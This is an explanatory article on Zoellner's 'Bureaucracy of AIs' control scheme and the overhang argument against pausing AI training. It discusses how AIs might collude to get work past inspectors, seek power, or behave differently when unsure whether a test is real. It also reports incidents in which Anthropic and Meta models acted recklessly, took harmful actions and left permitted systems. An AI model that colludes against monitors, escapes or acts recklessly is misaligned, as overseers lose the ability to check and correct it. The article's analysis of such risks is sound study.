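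Zoellner compared his design to a blockchain, which combines many untrusted participants into a system people can trust. A blockchain's participants, however, are separate owners with their own money at stake. He also expected human-level AIs to have trouble conspiring, because people often fail to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. But people fail partly because neither player knows what the other will do, and two copies of a model have much better grounds for predicting each other.

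Using different models would help, but perhaps less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The study measured exam errors rather than betrayals, but an inspector that shares a problem solver's mistake will approve the work.

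A forum user doubted that anyone could build a safe bureaucracy out of unsafe parts. Another replied that the aim was only to build a system that fails less often than its parts, which people could then use to make better parts. This goal is easier to defend, and Zoellner has an argument for it that doesn't assume the AIs are independent. People can check a human-level AI's work much more easily than a superintelligence's, and an AI kept at the capability level its makers tested is less likely to surprise them.

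### What did JustisMills object to?

JustisMills thought the starting conditions were so strict that meeting them would be harder than building the Bureaucracy afterwards. Zoellner replied that any safe AI should meet them, and that anyone whose AI refused to be unplugged or tried to escape should stop. That is a good reason to want the conditions, but it doesn't make them easier to meet, so much of the alignment work would have to happen before the Bureaucracy started operating.

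Zoellner had also written that none of the AIs would seek power. JustisMills thought they all would, almost by definition, because an AI that wants to perform well gains by influencing whichever AIs check its performance, as long as the police don't catch it. Zoellner conceded that the AIs would have goals and try to advance them, but said each would have a fixed role and would last only as long as its task, so none would flatter a boss for promotion or look for extra work to justify hiring more staff. He said this would reduce many of the problems of bureaucracy without solving all of them.

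His reply is about careers, so it doesn't address JustisMills's worry about what happens within a single job. Even an AI that will be gone by evening has a reason to get its work past the inspector before then.

JustisMills also predicted that people could read too few of the messages to be useful. Zoellner answered that they could read a large share during training and fewer later, because the AI would not know whether it was in a simulation or working on a real problem. In another comment, Zoellner argued that a simulation indistinguishable from reality was possible in principle, using a tiny fraction of the resources a civilisation might eventually have. He thought a better objection was that simulating a paperclip maximiser's world would mean simulating the murder of billions of people.

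The plan assumes that an AI unsure whether its situation is real will behave as if it might be. The Claude incidents show that a model can instead act recklessly because it believes nothing real is at stake.

Zoellner accepted only the objection about cost outright. JustisMills pointed out that while one laboratory paid for dozens of copies and the research to organise them, a second would put its single human-level model to work at scale and a third would build something superhuman without the safeguards. "Yes. I 100% bite this bullet," Zoellner wrote. He asked anyone who knew how to build an aligned superintelligence to do that instead, and anyone planning to release an unaligned one not to. But he had used competition as an argument against formal proofs, and that argument applies equally to the Bureaucracy. He also acknowledged a moral problem, since the design creates and then destroys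 many human-level AIs, which may be wrong if such minds deserve protection.

JustisMills also doubted that answering questions was the main use for human-level AI, since people can already do it. Running factories and staffing help lines seemed more valuable. Zoellner said an oracle was an interesting compromise between safety and usefulness. An AI that only plays Go would be safer, and one that drives tractors would be more useful but would need a longer list of precautions, which an oracle could help write. Developers have since mostly chosen to build the more useful kinds of AI.

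### Can every problem be divided?

Zoellner's design resembles two older ideas. In factored cognition, which the nonprofit Ought was studying by 2018, people break a hard question into small pieces and give each piece to someone who sees little of the rest. In iterated amplification, or IDA, an AI works with several copies of itself, and its makers then train a new AI to imitate the whole group. They repeat this with the new AI and hope that each generation becomes more capable while staying aligned. Zoellner added inspectors and police because he trusted his AIs less. He also suggested that a Bureaucracy might design a slightly superhuman, weakly aligned AI, and that people could build the next Bureaucracy from that AI.

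All these schemes need problems that divide well. In a forum discussion of factored cognition, a commenter noted that production lines and competitive markets divide work successfully, but that solving alignment this way requires dividing every part of the problem, and fails if even one part can't be divided.

Zoellner's own example shows both the strength and the limits of dividing a problem among many workers. The Busy Beaver problem is to find the most steps that a Turing machine, a very simple imaginary computer, can take before stopping, among all machines of a given size. He chose machines with three internal states and three symbols. Managers would sort the machines into types, problem solvers would time them or prove that they never stop, and inspectors would verify the proofs. In 2024 an online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge used much the same approach to show that the answer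 for five states and two symbols is 47,176,870 steps, and a computer checked the proof. But in 2023 Shawn Ligocki had found a machine in Zoellner's version, nicknamed Bigfoot, that may be much harder to settle. Whether it stops depends on a notoriously difficult kind of number problem, which sorting the other machines more efficiently would not help solve.

Another commenter denied that such a system would be a superintelligence. The commenter argued that nobody can organise people of average intelligence into a John von Neumann, the mathematician they used as a standard example of genius, let alone into a mind 12 standard deviations above average. If ability follows a bell curve, about one person in 3.5 million is at least 5 standard deviations above average and about one in 800 billion is at least 7 above, so nobody 12 above would ever have lived.

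The Effective Altruism Forum page *are corporations superintelligent* makes a similar distinction. A company can design every part of a smartphone because the work splits into pieces one person can handle, but ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity as Einstein did. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat a team of tens of thousands who voted on each move over the internet. He needed 62 moves and said he had never put so much effort into a game, so the team had played far above the level of its typical member.

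Someone replied that reducing the danger from AI may not require a mind of that kind. A hundred people 5 standard deviations above average, thinking for a thousand years each, might design nanotechnology or find a better way to align AI. The commenter thought committees gain little from more members but a lot from more time. AIs that run fast could do this thinking in much less calendar time, but they would still need some. This is one reason the reply offers little help in a fast takeoff, and Zoellner himself said his plan was probably not relevant to that case.

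### What could it solve?

Zoellner's rule was that a Bureaucracy could solve any problem that a well-funded team of human scientists would eventually solve. His examples were nanomachines, brain emulation, a fusion reactor, picking winning stocks and curing ageing. JustisMills doubted there was strong reason to expect people to achieve brain emulation or cure ageing. Zoellner replied that brain emulation was largely the tedious work of tracing neurons, but admitted that curing ageing was "stretching a little".

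He thought the design would work best where people can check the answer, as with a reactor, so he said it was probably unsuited to solving alignment, which involves subjective questions about human values. This doubt is hard to reconcile with his hope of reaching a full solution by using each Bureaucracy to design the AIs for the next.

Zoellner's list of problems that were probably out of reach included P versus NP, the Riemann hypothesis, a unified theory of physics and the hard problem of consciousness, which asks why physical processes come with experience. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, was proved with AI in November 2026. This contradicts Zoellner only if a team of roughly human-level AIs could have found the proof, because he made no prediction about what a single, much stronger model could do. But the result shows that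 his rule is hard to apply in advance, since nobody in 2022 could tell whether a proof would need superhuman insight or only more work of an ordinary kind.

Experiments on teams of AI agents are a more direct test. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team, giving them the same tools and similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a team with a central coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

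Checking helped, though less than Zoellner's two-AI example implies. Teams whose members worked separately made about 17 times as many errors as a single agent, and adding a coordinator reduced that to about 4 times. These were honest mistakes by 2025 models, so the experiment is weak evidence about treachery. Teamwork also brought little benefit, and sometimes did harm, once a single agent could complete about 45% of a task's test cases. If that pattern holds for stronger models, developers will have less reason to pay for a Bureaucracy as their individual AIs improve.

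## Would pausing large training runs make AI more dangerous?

Zoellner gave the Bureaucracy good odds only if takeoff lasts at least a few years, and he thought a pause could make takeoff shorter because of what people on LessWrong call overhang. Overhang is the hardware, algorithms and money that build up unused during a pause and that developers can use quickly once it ends. AI might then gain several years' worth of ability in a few months, leaving people less time to study each stage.

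### Why might a rebound be slow?

Zoellner made his case in replies to *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post written in August 2023 and published later. The post objects that people who bring up overhang often leave their conclusion unclear. Some mean that a pause would do more harm than good, while others mean only that faster growth afterwards would cancel part of the benefit, which someone who wants a pause can also believe.

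The author said that arguing a pause is harmful overall requires two claims. The first is that most progress on alignment will come from studying models that are close to superhuman. The second is that AI would rebound so fast after a pause that researchers would reach each level of capability knowing less than they would have without the pause. The author disputed only the second claim.

Suppose AI can gain one point of capability at each of ten steps, or stay at zero for nine steps and gain all ten points in the last. Anyone who thinks the smooth path is safer assumes that the danger begins near ten points rather than at two or seven, that the paused world would catch up completely in one step, and that lessons from weaker models still apply to dangerous ones. The author thought a complete catch-up unlikely because a pause would reduce demand for everything that drives progress. Chipmakers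 would invest less in research and factories, fewer people would enter the field, and companies would spend less on the tools that large training runs need. Many improvements also depend on earlier ones, so developers could not make them all at once when the pause ended.

The post's author also described delay as the direct effect of a pause and the rebound as a side effect of that delay. Side effects are sometimes larger than direct effects, but the author thought people should assume they aren't until someone has worked through the details.

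How much time researchers lose with advanced models depends on how long takeoff would last without a pause and how long developers would need to use up the backlog after one. If both are two years, researchers lose no time. They lose much only if developers use up the backlog within months, or a year at most. This reasoning works best for people who expect the last stretch to go quickly even without a pause. Zoellner thought it could be slower, in which case a rebound could take more time away from researchers. The author considered a very slow takeoff implausible but offered no argument for that.

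### How did Zoellner get to 32,000?

Zoellner replied with a calculation. He imagined a three-year pause in which Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, released three new generations of graphics card. He said the RTX 4090 was four times better than the 3090 at running models. Three more steps of that size would let a billion dollars buy 64 times as much computation:

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

He assumed that a pause would cap only the largest training runs, so researchers could keep improving algorithms on smaller models. Hobbyists trying to run language models on their own machines, he noted, had already found many of the ways to make them faster. Since algorithms had historically improved faster than hardware, he allowed them another factor of 64:

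64 × 64 = 4,096

Finally, companies would be willing to spend more as the economic value of AI became obvious. Zoellner said the largest runs had been growing threefold a year, and he used a cautious twofold, which makes eight over three years:

4,096 × 8 = 32,768

He rounded this to 32,000. He argued that even people who saw no special value in studying near-superhuman models should agree that "large discontinuous changes are risky".

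Zoellner's hardware figure is too high. Nvidia released the 3090 in September 2020, the 4090 in October 2022 and the 5090 in January 2025. At that pace, three generations take more than six years, and a three-year pause would include one or two. The gains were also smaller than he assumed. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the 4090 is about 2.3 times as fast as the 3090, while the 5090 is only about 1.3 times as fast as the 4090 and cost $400 more at launch. His factor of four is more accurate for models that use shorter, less precise numbers, which newer chips process faster, but engineers can shorten the numbers only so far.

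The research group Epoch AI has published estimates for all three factors. In 2023 it found that the amount of computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. In 2024 it found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, which makes algorithms about 23 times more efficient every three years (2 to the power 4.5). The cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, faster than Zoellner assumed.

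| Growth over three years | Zoellner's figure | From Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 64 | 2.7 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 64 | 23 |
| Spending on the largest run | 8 | 14 |
| Total | about 32,000 | about 850 |

The total of 850 is rough. Epoch's range for the halving time was five to fourteen months, and varying that estimate alone gives totals from about 200 to 5,500. Its data also stop in 2023, before reasoning models, so algorithms may have improved faster since then. Algorithms would have to become nearly ten times more efficient every year to bring the total back to 32,000 with the other two estimates unchanged.

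Epoch also measured the growth of the largest training runs directly, at four to five times a year. That is more than chips and budgets alone explain, partly because companies also trained for longer. Combining this rate with the estimate for algorithms gives total growth of about 1,400 to 2,800 times. So Zoellner's figure was probably at least ten times too high, but thousandfold growth would still be enormous. By comparison, GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much computation to train as GPT-3.

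### How much of the growth would a pause store up?

None of these totals measures what a pause adds, because chips and algorithms would improve, and budgets would grow, at least as fast over the same three years without one. Developers would then use the gains as they arrived. Zoellner's figure of 32,768 is 32 × 32 × 32, which implies that the largest runs would become 32 times more powerful every year even without a pause. A pause would combine three yearly increases into one large increase, provided developers could make it all at once.

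A cap on the largest runs wouldn't make all the growth accumulate, either. If the cap limits computation, developers can still use better algorithms in runs just below the limit, so new models benefit from them during the pause. Only hardware and money accumulate. On Zoellner's figures, the accumulated growth is then a factor of 64 × 8, or 512. On Epoch's, it is 2.7 × 14, or about 37. If the largest runs would otherwise have grown by a factor of four to five each year, it is between 64 and 125. That last range is close to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was large but which people had time to adjust to.

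Developers would need time to use even this much. A training run lasts for months, and one with fourteen times the budget needs a much larger data centre and power supply. Companies could prepare these in advance if they knew when the pause would end, which is one reason to worry about a pause with a fixed end date. But a government could raise the cap in stages. If it let the largest runs double in size every three months, developers would need about sixteen months to work through a 37-fold backlog.

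Better algorithms also weaken a cap by reducing the computation needed to train a model of a given capability. If that requirement halves every eight months, a model that needed 23 times the permitted computation at the start of the pause would fit under the limit three years later. To keep such a model out of reach, regulators would have to cut the limit by almost two-thirds every year.

### Would chipmakers keep investing?

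The rest of the exchange was mostly about hardware. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* cited the 2023 chip shortage as strong evidence against a sudden jump because it showed that chips were a bottleneck. Zoellner didn't follow this reasoning and asked, if chips are scarce now and plentiful after a pause, shouldn't that produce a spike?

The author answered that manufacturers had been cautious even in a boom, and would presumably be more cautious and spend less on new designs and factories if their largest customers suddenly bought less. The author asked whether Zoellner thought Nvidia ignored expected demand when planning, and whether the big laboratories would keep raising their budgets along a smooth curve if the pause lasted ten years.

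Zoellner offered other explanations for the shortage. Physical limits restrict how fast anyone can build chip factories, and Nvidia, as a near-monopoly, could raise its profits by producing less. Because he expected the monopoly to end, he called the situation at the time of his reply a hardware "underhang", with fewer chips on sale than a competitive market would supply. He also rejected the idea that demand came only from a few labs training the most advanced models. Nvidia had grown by selling graphics cards for video games, he argued, and demand for inference (running finished models for users) would keep rising during a pause.

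The point about games is weak. In its financial year ending in January 2023, Nvidia sold about $9 billion of gaming products and $15 billion of data-centre products. Two years later, those figures were $11 billion and $115 billion. Inference is a better argument, since Nvidia estimated in early 2024 that it accounted for about 40% of data-centre revenue over the previous year. Some of that spending would continue under a cap, but some depends on customers expecting better models. Zoellner was right that a pause wouldn't stop investment in chips. The author was also right that it would reduce that investment, though neither estimated by how much.

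A commenter who had read "Logan" thought the answer depended on the kind of pause. If governments stopped all AI research, only hardware would improve much and the author's reasoning would hold, but this seemed unrealistic to the commenter. The commenter thought that capping only the largest runs would produce "90% of the problem with overhang". Weaker companies could also use the pause to catch up with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so more companies would be racing when the pause ended.

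Another commenter preferred to delay chip factories, because companies can't easily make up a five-year delay to a large factory, while research on algorithms can recover from one much faster. This commenter thought existing commitments would keep money going into hardware for a few years anyway, and that people would avoid the field only if they expected a pause to last for many years. The commenter also worried that a cap on language models might push researchers towards designs that are harder to align. The person who had agreed with Zoellner shared that worry but thought a pause might also help, since developers might spend it building better agents around existing models, whose reasoning people can partly read.

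### What have critics and supporters said since?

Later critics on LessWrong thought events had weakened the overhang argument further. Progress in AI had accelerated chip production, and companies were building or restarting nuclear power plants to supply data centres. If fast progress brings in this much investment, a pause would presumably leave a smaller overhang than Zoellner expected. One critic thought overhang was a good reason to check the numbers in a particular pause proposal, but thought people were treating it as a refutation of pausing in general.

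A forum user defended a narrower version, in which governments might act only after AI had put huge numbers of people out of work and was already close to automating AI research. If they then capped computation but allowed work on algorithms, a small algorithmic improvement could produce a dangerous system under the cap. The critic replied that this requires several unlikely things to happen together: job losses must trigger the pause, the AI that causes them must be on the verge of automating research, and the pause must last long enough for hardware to build up but fail before safety researchers achieve anything useful. The two largely agreed that the last condition was doubtful. The scenario is a reason to cover algorithms in a pause agreement or to keep lowering the cap, but it gives little support to having no pause.

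The philosopher Nick Bostrom included overhang in a 2026 list of ways a pause could go wrong. A supporter of pausing answered that a real pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would end only by global consensus. Such a pause would remove most of the overhang, but it would require far more of governments than a cap on training runs. The supporter thought governments could manage it, because large data centres are no harder to control than nuclear material. This comparison is weaker for algorithms, which researchers can improve on ordinary computers.

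Outside the forum, opponents of a pause have mostly used other arguments. In August, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, replied to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had cited incidents in which companies lost control of their models. Cato blamed the Anthropic and Meta incidents on tests that accidentally gave the models internet access, and said some of Sanders's examples should encourage rapid AI growth. The set-up mistakes were real, but Anthropic also blamed its models' recklessness. Zoellner, by contrast, opposed a pause because he thought sudden progress was dangerous.

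### Is Zoellner an accelerationist?

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, usually because they expect the benefits to far outweigh the risks. One of the later critics complained that people use overhang to present acceleration as a safety measure. Zoellner's argument could be used that way, since anyone who accepts it has a reason to let the largest runs continue. But he asked for steady progress, and he thought a pause would make it less steady.

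The argument would support speeding up if a large backlog already existed, because developers could then use it before it grew. But Zoellner thought there was a hardware underhang at the time of the exchange. In his 2022 comment on coding assistants, he treated faster AI development as evidence about takeoff and didn't call for further acceleration.

Zoellner doubted that a worldwide halt was possible even before he made the overhang argument. In his 2022 survey he wrote that total global cooperation might freeze AI below human level long enough to develop brain emulation, which he thought would be safer. But he considered such cooperation next to impossible, because a single defector "could quickly amass staggering amounts of power". That leaves open whether a freeze would be good if it held. It also fits his later argument, since the temptation to defect grows as unused hardware and money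 build up.

Zoellner objected to table-flipping for a different reason. Yudkowsky's example was to build nanobots that melt every graphics processor in the world. Zoellner suggested that if AI was limited by computing power, a nuclear war would be simpler and would set civilisation back by a decade or two. He thought a move like this almost certainly existed, but he advised against it even for people who had no hope of solving alignment. He argued that they would do better to ask a superintelligence to solve it, and that they might be lucky enough to get one that was kind by nature.

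This is a weak reason not to start a nuclear war, though there are plenty of others. It compares having more time with a gamble that Zoellner called a last resort, and it assumes that people who are stuck now will still be stuck in ten or twenty years. If several approaches to alignment have a good chance of working, as he believes, extra years to develop them should help a lot, unless researchers can learn what they need only from more advanced models.

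Zoellner also supported some limits on AI. In *Bureaucracy of AIs* he wrote "Please stop!" to anyone building an AGI that failed his basic safety conditions, for example by trying to escape. When JustisMills doubted that a Bureaucracy could work fast enough to halt AI progress worldwide, Zoellner replied that he did not claim to solve global coordination. But he said one option for a developer with human-level AI and a six-month lead was to demonstrate the AI's dangers in the hope of scaring every government into restricting AGI. He didn't recommend this over the alternatives and said the choice would depend on the circumstances.

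His spending priorities don't fit the label well either. Asked where he would put a lot more money, he chose research on the Bureaucracy, because people knew so little about what makes a bureaucracy efficient rather than terrible. He advised people interested in alignment to "get good" at using machine learning on real problems and at designing systems with ideas from economics and game theory. Some of them would no doubt end up making AI more capable, but he recommended these skills as preparation for solving alignment.

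The condition in "Please stop!" is stricter than it may have looked in 2022. Even Anthropic's newer models sometimes took severely harmful actions in the simulated exercise they could solve only by leaving the permitted systems. Under Zoellner's rule, a developer would have to stop if they counted this behavior as trying to escape and thought the models were close to AGI.
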